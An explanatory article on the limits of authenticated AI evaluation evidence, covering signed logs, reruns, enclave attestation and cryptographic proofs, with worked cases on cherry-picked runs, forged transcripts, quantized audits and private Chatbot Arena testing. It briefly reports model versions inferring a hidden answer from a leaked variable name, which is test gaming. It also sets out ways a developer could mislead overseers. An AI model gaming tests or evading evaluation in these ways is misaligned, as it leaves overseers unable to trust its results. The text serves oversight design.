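# Why authenticated AI evaluation evidence can still mislead oversight

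## What is authenticated evaluation evidence, and what do overseers use it for?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that build the models, test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Overseers use the results to make decisions, most often about whether a developer may release a model to the public and with what safeguards. An overseer can be a company board, a regulator, a government institute, an auditor or an ordinary reader of a published report. Most overseers did not watch the test, so they depend on what the developer gives them.

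Authenticated evaluation evidence is evidence whose origin and integrity an overseer can check without trusting the party that presents it. The simplest kind is a digitally signed test record. Authentication makes a result hard to invent or edit afterwards, but the overseer still has to work out what the result means, and a genuine result can lead to the wrong decision.

### From a run to a decision

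The evidence begins with a run, which is one execution of a test on one version of a model with one set of settings. OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example because the company published a fair amount about how it got from test scores to a decision.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the flawed source code, the patch that fixed it, a short description of the bug and ordinary debugging tools. It then has five attempts per flaw to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

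An evaluation log records the model version, prompts, outputs, scores and settings for those attempts. Someone has to choose a rule for turning the outputs into a score. ExploitBench's grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code). If any of the five attempts runs arbitrary code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score for the flaw is the number of different signs that appeared across the attempts, divided by 16. A model that showed 12 signs but never ran arbitrary code would get 75%. The benchmark score is the average over all 41 flaws. Since its previous system card, OpenAI had changed the scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the software that executes the runs. These changes raised scores slightly. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI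 tried.

A score then goes into a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in its April 2025 version. These are levels of performance, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous ability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score does not automatically decide the finding. It may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study by experts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the protections around the model. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved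 safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework, so some of these steps may have changed.

For Astra, the safety claim concerned whether the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. On August 7, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not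 yet meet stricter security requirements.

The perfect ExploitBench score was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these old flaws in its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two "zero-days", flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a hardened browser with almost no human direction. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the real product. Adapting the attack to the official release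 took another 12 hours.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on September 3 and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of its test suites, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the suite's seven "Elite" challenges. Decision-makers had to weigh these results against the browser attack. The public had less information than they did, because the system card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report and omits, among other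 things, details that could help attackers.

### Who else relies on it

Governments have started to influence releases as well. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners.

Regulators mostly receive the evidence as written documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company plans to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a model report, along with its justification for accepting the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the process for EU purposes.

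Outside evaluators have more direct access to the evaluation runs. Some, like Irregular, test a model themselves and report back. OpenAI went further on November 16, 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company.

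How much an overseer can learn depends heavily on where along this path it receives the evidence. An evaluator with access to the logs can read what the model did. Someone with only the final report sees what its writers chose to include, which often gives little context. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, 1.15 on how they tested it, 0.35 on their access and resources, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. These scores rate only the reporting, so a low score means that a reader could not tell from the report whether the testing was sound.

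### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Three tools do most of the basic work of authentication, and all three are much older than the AI industry's interest in them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has shown a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An overseer who received the hash of a log in March can therefore check in June whether the log they are given is the same file. The hash doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true.

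A digital signature adds evidence of who signed the log. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software combines the private key with the log's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature belongs to this exact file and came from somebody who held the private key. But a developer could sign an invented log as easily as a real one, so showing that a run happened as recorded takes something stronger, such as a rerun, an isolated part of a processor called an enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof.

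An append-only log is a public register where people can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. An evaluation log records one run, while this register could hold the hashes of thousands of evaluation logs. The register has a fingerprint that depends on every entry so far, so if someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches the copies that other people saved. Web browsers already use such registers to catch fraudulent website certificates. A developer could enter the hash of an evaluation log on the day of the run and later prove that the file existed by then, without revealing its contents. But if nobody enters a run, the omission leaves no visible gap in the register.

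### Five questions inside the word "verified"

When a developer calls a test result "verified", the word can cover any of five different questions:

1. Is the record genuine? That is, did this model really produce these outputs on this test?
2. Is the record unaltered since then?
3. Is the set of records complete? Completeness means that the evidence includes every relevant run, and not only chosen ones.
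4. Does the test measure the right thing? Researchers call this validity: the degree to which a test measures what the overseer's question is about.
5. Does the stated conclusion follow from the results?

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. Astra did score 100% on ExploitBench, and a signed log would have let any outsider confirm that. The score would still have overstated how well the model attacks flaws it has never seen, which is a problem of the fourth kind.

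Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar distinction in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they consider how one country might check another's model evaluations. They name three difficulties: ensuring that the evaluators have the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. Enclaves can help with the first two. They are much less hopeful about the third, and warn that even after engineers solve the security problems, evaluators may still be unable to assess many important properties of AI systems because the science of evaluation is so young.

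A more basic difficulty with the fifth question is that the conclusion has to be definite enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions, so they need to see the evidence. Authentication can reduce the need for the first kind of trust but does very little to reduce the need for the second. Her complaint about imprecision applies less to a claim like "the model solved fewer than 25 of these 100 tasks", which anyone with the log can check by counting. The imprecision in that case is in the inference from the count to the danger.

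### Misleading evidence without a liar

Ordinary mistakes produce the same effects as deliberate cheating. Some developers may cheat, and Staufer and colleagues point out that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence the reporting, but those incentives are not evidence of intent.

Astra's system card contains several such errors. Nineteen days after publishing it, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Even if the logs of those runs were genuine, unaltered and validly signed, the published values would still have been wrong. Another test asked models to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The designers deliberately did not reveal that each set held exactly one true binder, but a variable name in the test environment included the phrase "single_true",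 and some interim versions of the model inferred this from it. OpenAI's staff found the problem by reading transcripts, and it was one of the reasons they retired the test. Such errors do not always favor the developer. The contamination of ExploitBench, if anything, made Astra look more dangerous than the test could justify.

The developer's motive often makes no difference to an overseer deciding whether to allow a release. A model that can break into a bank's systems can do so whether its developer hid a failed test or misconfigured the test by mistake. Motive matters afterwards, when the overseer has to choose between a penalty and a repair.

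### Twenty-one out of a hundred

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model, and a regulator has set a threshold, the level of ability at which a policy or law calls for action. The developer must show that the model solves fewer than 25 of 100 cyberattack tasks. If the model solves 25 or more, the developer must add safeguards before release.

The developer submits a signed log containing a hash of the model, a hash of the task set, the settings, a full transcript of each attempt, and the grader's verdicts, with 21 solved and 79 failed. The regulator verifies the signature using the developer's public key. The file's hash matches an entry in a public register from the day of the run. A clerk recounts the verdicts and also gets 21 solved. This example also assumes that the run took place exactly as recorded, which the signature alone could not establish.

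So the record is genuine and unaltered, and the model appears to have passed, with room to solve three more tasks before failing. But different circumstances could have produced the same record. The developer might have planned and done only one run, or it might have done a dozen and submitted the one with the lowest score. The 100 tasks might have little to do with the attacks that worry the regulator, or an engineer might have left out a tool the model needed without noticing. In each case, the regulator would receive an identical file with a valid signature.

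## What do signed logs, reruns, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs establish?

The regulator in the hypothetical case had to assume that the developer really ran the 100 cyberattack tasks and wrote down what happened. Signed logs, reruns, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can each replace part of that assumption with a check. Each method in that list generally relies less on the developer's word than the one before it and takes more resources.

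### Signed and timestamped logs

Checking a log's signature and its entry in the public register takes a fraction of a second on a laptop, but the check would also pass if the developer had typed all 100 transcripts by hand. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) argues that a signed model output is still enough for many uses, since people already rely on software publishers' signatures in the same way. The comparison works less well for safety tests. People who install signed software trust the publisher and mostly worry that a stranger has tampered with the program, whereas a regulator reading a developer's own test results has to consider whether the developer falsified them.

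A signed log is stronger evidence when the signer has less at stake. If an outside auditor ran the test and signed the log, the developer can't alter the result without the auditor's key. The regulator then has to trust that the auditor is honest and knows what it tested. An auditor that accessed the model over the internet may have had no way to tell which version it was testing.

The date in the register shows that the file existed by then, but not how long before then it was created, so a developer could register a log today from a test of last year's model. An overseer can send the developer a fresh random number and require it in the log, which shows that the developer finished the file after receiving the number. The run itself could still be older, since anyone can paste a number into an old transcript.

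Even so, a signed log commits the developer to one account of what happened. Anyone who later reruns a task or obtains another copy of a transcript can compare the result or copy with that account. Signed logs also help with honest mistakes. When OpenAI corrected Astra's misconfigured HealthBench runs, signed logs of the original and corrected runs would have let outsiders compare the settings and see the mistake.

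### Rerunning the test

An overseer can check whether a log was invented by running the test again. To make the comparison fair, the developer "pins" everything that could affect the result by fixing exact versions of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the tasks, the prompts, the grader and the inference software (the program that feeds prompts to the model and collects its output). The developer publishes a hash of each. The overseer then runs the test with the same versions and settings and compares the new log with the old one.

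The two logs may differ even if everyone was honest. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Both runs draw the same random numbers if they start the random number generator from the same value, called a seed. The software can also avoid random choice by always picking the most probable token.

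Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, splits long sums into many pieces. The order in which it adds them can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the transcript may then change too. In a hacking test, the model could issue a different command, get a different reply from the target and end up with a different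 verdict.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* reports that common inference software normally gives identical results when the version and other conditions stay fixed. The researcher repeated the runs many times, including on different hardware. The only true randomness came from parallel parts of a calculation adding their numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finished. The inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model avoids this source of randomness, and its output does not depend on how many requests the server handles together.

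An overseer also needs a rule for what counts as a match. The strictest rule, requiring identical text, would reject genuine logs produced on slightly different hardware. A looser method, Token-DiFR, compares the tokens in the log with those a trusted copy of the model would have picked with the same seed, and allows for small numerical differences. According to MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, the method needs no more than 300 tokens of output to detect that a provider used a compressed 4-bit version of a model. Its accuracy was above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A variant that also records compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

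With a rule like this, the overseer doesn't have to repeat the whole test. Suppose the model in the hypothetical case really solved 26 tasks, and the developer rewrote five successful transcripts as failures to get to 21. The regulator is worried about hidden successes, so it can rerun only tasks from the 79 recorded failures. If it reruns *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of missing all five forgeries is the number of ways to choose *n* transcripts from the 74 real failures, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 79. For 20 reruns this is about 22%, so the regulator has about a 78% chance of catching at least one forgery. With 35 reruns, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 95%.

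Comparing only the final scores is a much weaker check. If the model had a 21% chance of solving each task and the overseer reran all 100 with new seeds, the model would typically solve between about 17 and 25. Roughly one rerun in five would reach 25 or more, which is over the regulator's threshold. A second score of 25 would therefore cast doubt on whether a single run can show which side of the threshold the model is on, but it would be no evidence that the first log was false.

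Reruns also pose a practical problem because someone other than the developer has to be able to run the model. Anyone with the hardware can run a model with public weights. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret, so an overseer would have to work on the developer's premises or send the prompts to the developer's servers. An overseer that uses the servers must again trust the developer about which model answers.

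A rerun can reproduce a score exactly without showing what kind of system produced it. The blog post *Flawed Model QED-1 Does Math ×60,000 Faster Than Claude* describes the launch of a supposed AI model that scored 100% on all 15,023 items of a public arithmetic test and gave exactly the same output every time. Both claims were true, but QED-1 was an ordinary program that matched each question against a fixed set of patterns, with no machine-learning model. Rerunning the test through its public interface would have confirmed the score every time.

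### Attestation from an enclave

An enclave addresses the problem of secret weights by giving the developer and the overseer a computer that neither can secretly interfere with. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the hardware works. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.) The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. As the enclave starts up, the processor hashes each layer of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected record. The chip also contains a unique secret key, which authenticates a separate signing key. The processor signs the record with that signing key, and the signed record is called the attestation. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

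Hardware attestation identifies software only by its hash, so it can prove that a program ran unaltered, but somebody has to read the code to find out what the program does. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how this can work when companies process customers' prompts inside enclaves. The company publishes its source code and the hash of the finished program, and an auditor checks that the hash matches the one in the attestation. Public logs keep old attestations and code changes, so the auditor can find out months later what ran on a given day.

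An attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an assistant bot in an enclave rented from Amazon and confirms that it is exactly the right program. The bot sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs elsewhere. The attestation is valid, but it covers nothing that happens on Anthropic's side. An evaluation program that ran in an enclave and sent its questions to a developer's ordinary servers would have the same gap. The overseer would know that the program sent the right questions and received answers, but not what produced those answers.

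### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, close this gap by putting the model and the test into the same enclave. They have in mind a developer who won't reveal the weights, an auditor who won't reveal the test questions in case the developer trains on them, and users who have no reason to trust either one. The auditor first agrees on the test program and the questions with a regulator. The protocol then runs as follows:

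1. **Preparing the model.** Enclaves have limited memory, so the developer may need to shrink the model first. It does this by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The developer checks the enclave's attestation and sends the model in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave makes the smaller version, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.
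2. **Running the audit.** A fresh enclave starts up. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area, so that neither party's code can interfere with the attestation. It produces one overall result.
3. **Publishing the result.** The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the result. The statement goes into an append-only public log.
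4. **Proving it to a user.** Later, the developer serves the model to the public from another enclave. This enclave fetches the earlier attestations from the log and stops if the hash of the model it has loaded doesn't match. Each user gets a reply together with an attestation that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply. Someone who receives a harmful reply can use the attestation to show a regulator that the audit missed something.

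Without the last step, a developer could have a cautious model audited and then serve a different one, and the signed audit report would look the same. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the check also catches accidents, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version.

Users still have to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves with physical attacks, so the guarantee depends on how well a particular chip resists them. An attestation identifies the enclave's firmware and starting software, so users can reject versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also make it easier to steal the weights or the questions, because an attacker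 would need to break only one enclave. Gloria Z thinks the biggest unsolved problem is auditing the hardware itself.

Users also have to trust that the test is a good one, because they see only its hash and one overall result, not the questions. The hash does let them tell that two models were given the same test.

### Three genuine scores for one model

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), a summarising test, and a test of how often the model produces toxic text. They also ran the 4-bit model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

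| Set-up | Weights | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and a little over eight minutes on the GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. The paper's text gives this ratio as 21.7, but by its own prices that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave. The enclave itself only about doubles the cost, and most of the rest comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a much faster GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to as little as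 five times.

Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode with its own attestation and can exchange encrypted data with an enclave on the main processor. But the largest models need many GPUs, and Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that frontier models were still too large for a single enclave. To audit their strongest models this way, developers would for now have to shrink them drastically or spread them over several enclaves.

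The MMLU scores illustrate the risk in shrinking a model. The attested score was 51.4%, or 257 correct answers out of 500. The 16-bit version on the GPU, which also had a longer context (the amount of text the model can take in at once), scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues also cite a published score of 66.7% for a Llama model whose prompts included five worked examples, and they attribute the difference between that score and 58.9% to the prompting. All three scores can be genuine, and an enclave could in principle have attested each of them. If a rule required extra safeguards for models scoring above 55%, the attested version would not need them, but the 16-bit version would.

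Excluding the answers that the grader couldn't read gives a fourth candidate score for the attested run, 57.4%. This implies that about 52 of the 500 answers were unreadable, and some of those may have been correct but in the wrong format. The enclave would run the scoring rule faithfully with or without this exclusion, but the choice changes the result by six points.

Schnabl and colleagues present the preparation step as a way for a developer to deploy the full model while convincing others that an audit of the small one is a valid approximation. The attestation proves that the small model came from the large one, but how similarly they behave has to be tested separately. In the prototype, the similarity depended on the benchmark. The toxicity rate hardly changed, at 2.4% for the attested model and 2.6% for the 16-bit one, a difference of about one reply in 500, but quantization lowered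 the summarising score from 0.58 to 0.47. An overseer therefore can't apply one standard correction for quantization. When an audit is meant to establish whether a model can do harm, understating the deployed model's ability is the dangerous kind of error.

Scores on the three 4-bit runs also ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, a gap of 20 questions, which the paper attributes to random token choice. An attestation authenticates one of these runs but doesn't show how typical its score was.

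Other researchers are trying to make audits like this easier to set up. *Cove*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, observes that earlier projects built a custom protocol for every new combination of parties and secrets. Cove supplies standard parts that can be combined into longer, multi-stage audits. Its open-source version has run a complete benchmark with confidential materials on Intel's enclave technology. Using standard parts saves engineering work, but the parties still have to trust the chip, and an attested test can still be a poor one.

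### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust special hardware. It works because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. A checker can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. After 20 tries, with a new random list each time, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million.

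Running a language model is mostly multiplications like this one. Modern proof systems use more complex mathematics, but they too catch errors by testing a calculation at random points. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the model's weights from the checker.

For years, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using them to verify a closed model's benchmark scores, which outsiders otherwise had to take on trust, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. Their method proves which outputs the model produced on a dataset and packages the proofs into a certificate for the evaluation. At the time of the Attestable Audits prototype, Schnabl and colleagues still judged this approach orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

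In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that considerably reduces the computation these proofs require. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment is a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one exact set of weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and that it then covers about 16 million requests. For each request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed weights generated the response's tokens. The system uses hash functions to replace a back-and-forth between prover and checker with a single file, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the provider.

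Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. One H100 GPU produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. But it is much faster than before. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that the only earlier proof for the same model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it handles requests in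 batches.

The time and storage that proofs require are already manageable for a test with short questions and answers. If someone ran 500 MMLU questions through Maverick and each filled the full 1,024 tokens, generating the proofs would take about 80 minutes on one GPU. The proofs would take up about 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take less than two and a half hours.

FlashProve can't handle the tests that matter most for severe risks, because it is limited to 1,024 tokens of context per request, less than a thousand words of English. In ExploitBench the model works with source code and debugging tools over a series of steps, and Astra's attack on the hardened browser lasted 29 hours. Speed is also a problem in live use. The rate of 110 tokens a second depends on handling 24 requests together after the model has answered them. For a single request it drops to about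 17 tokens a second, so a full-length proof takes about a minute.

The provider also has to specify a fixed rule for how the software chose each token, and the proof has to tie the reply to that rule and to any random numbers it uses. A model that picks tokens at random gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so proving only that the weights could have produced a reply establishes almost nothing.

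An overseer who uses FlashProve has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote one of FlashProve's two checking programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments, and used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. The faster program, meant for daily use, agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs, so people still have to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

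Constantin lists outside evaluators among the possible users, since they often can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. If the evaluator and the customers all check their proofs against the same commitment, they know they are dealing with the same weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that provable inference would also help developers detect insiders who tamper with a deployed model.

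Customers could request proofs for a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If a provider secretly answered 1% of requests with another model, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies. Among a million requests of similar length, proving 299 would add less than 3% to the total GPU time, even if each proof took 95 times as much GPU time as a normal request. The provider would have to keep the data needed to make proofs later, and it mustn't know in advance which requests customers will pick.

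*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to apply random checks inside the calculation. The provider records the steps in a tree of hashes and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on a small image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, an older language model, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the random sample may miss a deviation that affects only a few steps.

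Even a complete proof of every reply would leave out much of an evaluation. If the grader is a simple program, the overseer can rerun it on the proven replies. If the grader is another AI model, its grades need their own proofs, and cryptography cannot certify a human expert's judgement. When the model uses tools, the proof covers what the model wrote in response to a tool's output, but does not show that the tool worked. Products also have parts outside the weights, such as hidden instructions and filters that block dangerous requests, so two services with the same commitment could behave quite differently.

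### The tools against the five questions

The table compares the tools on the five questions that the word "verified" can cover. The tools differ almost entirely in the first two columns. Combining them also helps with those two questions. For example, an auditor could put the hash of a FlashProve commitment in a signed log, or rerun part of an attested test on other hardware. The answers in the remaining columns depend on which runs people report, which tests they choose and how they reason from the results.

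| Tool | Is the record genuine? | Is it unaltered? | Is the set of records complete? | Does the test measure the right thing? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, timestamped log | Only if the signer is honest and well informed | Yes, since the signing | No; unregistered runs leave no trace | No, though readers can inspect the tasks if the log includes them | No |
| Rerun from pinned code | Yes, within the margin for a match, if the overseer knows which model is answering | Yes, for the parts that the overseer reruns | No | No; a rerun repeats the test's flaws | No |
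| Enclave attestation | Yes, if the chip is secure and someone has checked the code | Yes | No; it covers only the runs that somebody presents | No; secret questions make this harder to judge | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes for the model's replies, if the proof system and checking program are sound | Yes | No; it covers only the replies that come with proofs | No | No |

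## How can genuine runs mislead when only some are reported?

A digital signature covers only one file, so a log from a developer's only run and one picked from 27 logs pass the same check.

In the hypothetical case, the regulator's log shows that the model solved 21 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and the rule requires extra safeguards at 25 or more. To judge how reassuring that score is, the regulator needs to know how many runs the developer did and how it chose this one.

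### The lowest of 27 runs

Suppose the model's true success rate on tasks like these is 30%, so the developer should add the safeguards. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 0.3, the number of tasks solved in a run of 100 has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. A single run scores below 25 about 11% of the time, but 21 or lower only about 3% of the time. A regulator who knew that the developer had done only one run could therefore take some reassurance from a score of 21.

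With 27 runs, that reassurance no longer holds. The lowest of 27 independent results from a bell-shaped distribution is, on average, two standard deviations below the mean. Here, that is 30 − 2 × 4.6, or about 21. Each run has a 0.886 chance of scoring 25 or above, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.886^27, or about 4%. The developer therefore has about a 96% chance of holding at least one genuine log that passes.

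| Independent runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one run is below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11% |
| 3 | 26 | 30% |
| 5 | 25 | 45% |
| 10 | 23 | 70% |
| 27 | 21 | 96% |

Six runs are enough for a better than even chance. The unreported logs would have resolved the question, because the average of all 27 scores would very probably be within two points of 30.

### How far scores really spread

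The 4.6 figure is right if the developer draws 100 new tasks from a large pool for every run. If the developer uses the same 100 tasks each time, scores usually vary less, because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes "data variance", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction variance", which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Only prediction variance can change the score when the developer reruns the same tasks.

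For example, the model might always solve 20 of the tasks, never solve 60, and solve the other 20 half the time. Its average score is still 30, but only the 20 uncertain tasks vary, so the standard deviation drops to √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2. The chance that a single run falls below 25 is then about 0.6%, and the chance that at least one of 27 does is about 15%, which is much higher but far from a near-certainty.

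Measurements on real models suggest that the narrower spread is common. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates, for several models on a code benchmark, what share of the variance comes from lasting differences between tasks. The shares range from 0.59 to 0.95, compared with 0.76 in the example above. In the hypothetical test, shares in that range would give a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.9 points, and the lowest of 27 runs would score between 24 and 28 on average. The estimates hold for one sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Results on long hacking tasks could well vary more, because small differences can add up over the course of a task.

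Choosing among model versions, prompts or settings widens the spread of scores again. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) treats the total variance of a score as the sum of the variance between runs of one configuration and the variance between configurations. Suppose the developer tries 27 configurations whose true averages differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. With the fixed task list, the variance between runs is 5, so the total variance is 5 + 16 = 21 and the standard deviation is about 4.6 points. The expected lowest score is again 21, even though the task list is fixed.

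### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names, received the scores privately, and published only the score of the version they released.

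The public data didn't include these private tests, so the researchers used a script to look for them. Between January and March 2025, it entered 5,864 comparisons and asked the models who they were. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking. According to the replies, 27 code-named models on the main leaderboard came from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and ten came from Google. Including the separate leaderboard for models that process images, Meta had 43.

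Models' statements about their own origins are imperfect evidence. Two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves only once, and several other models said they were ChatGPT, although Singh and colleagues attribute them to LMArena, the leaderboard's operator. But most of the Meta variants gave the same answer many times, and the exact count hardly affects the argument. A bigger limitation is that the researchers never saw the private scores. They could show that Meta could have picked the best of 27 variants, but not whether it chose by score or how much it gained.

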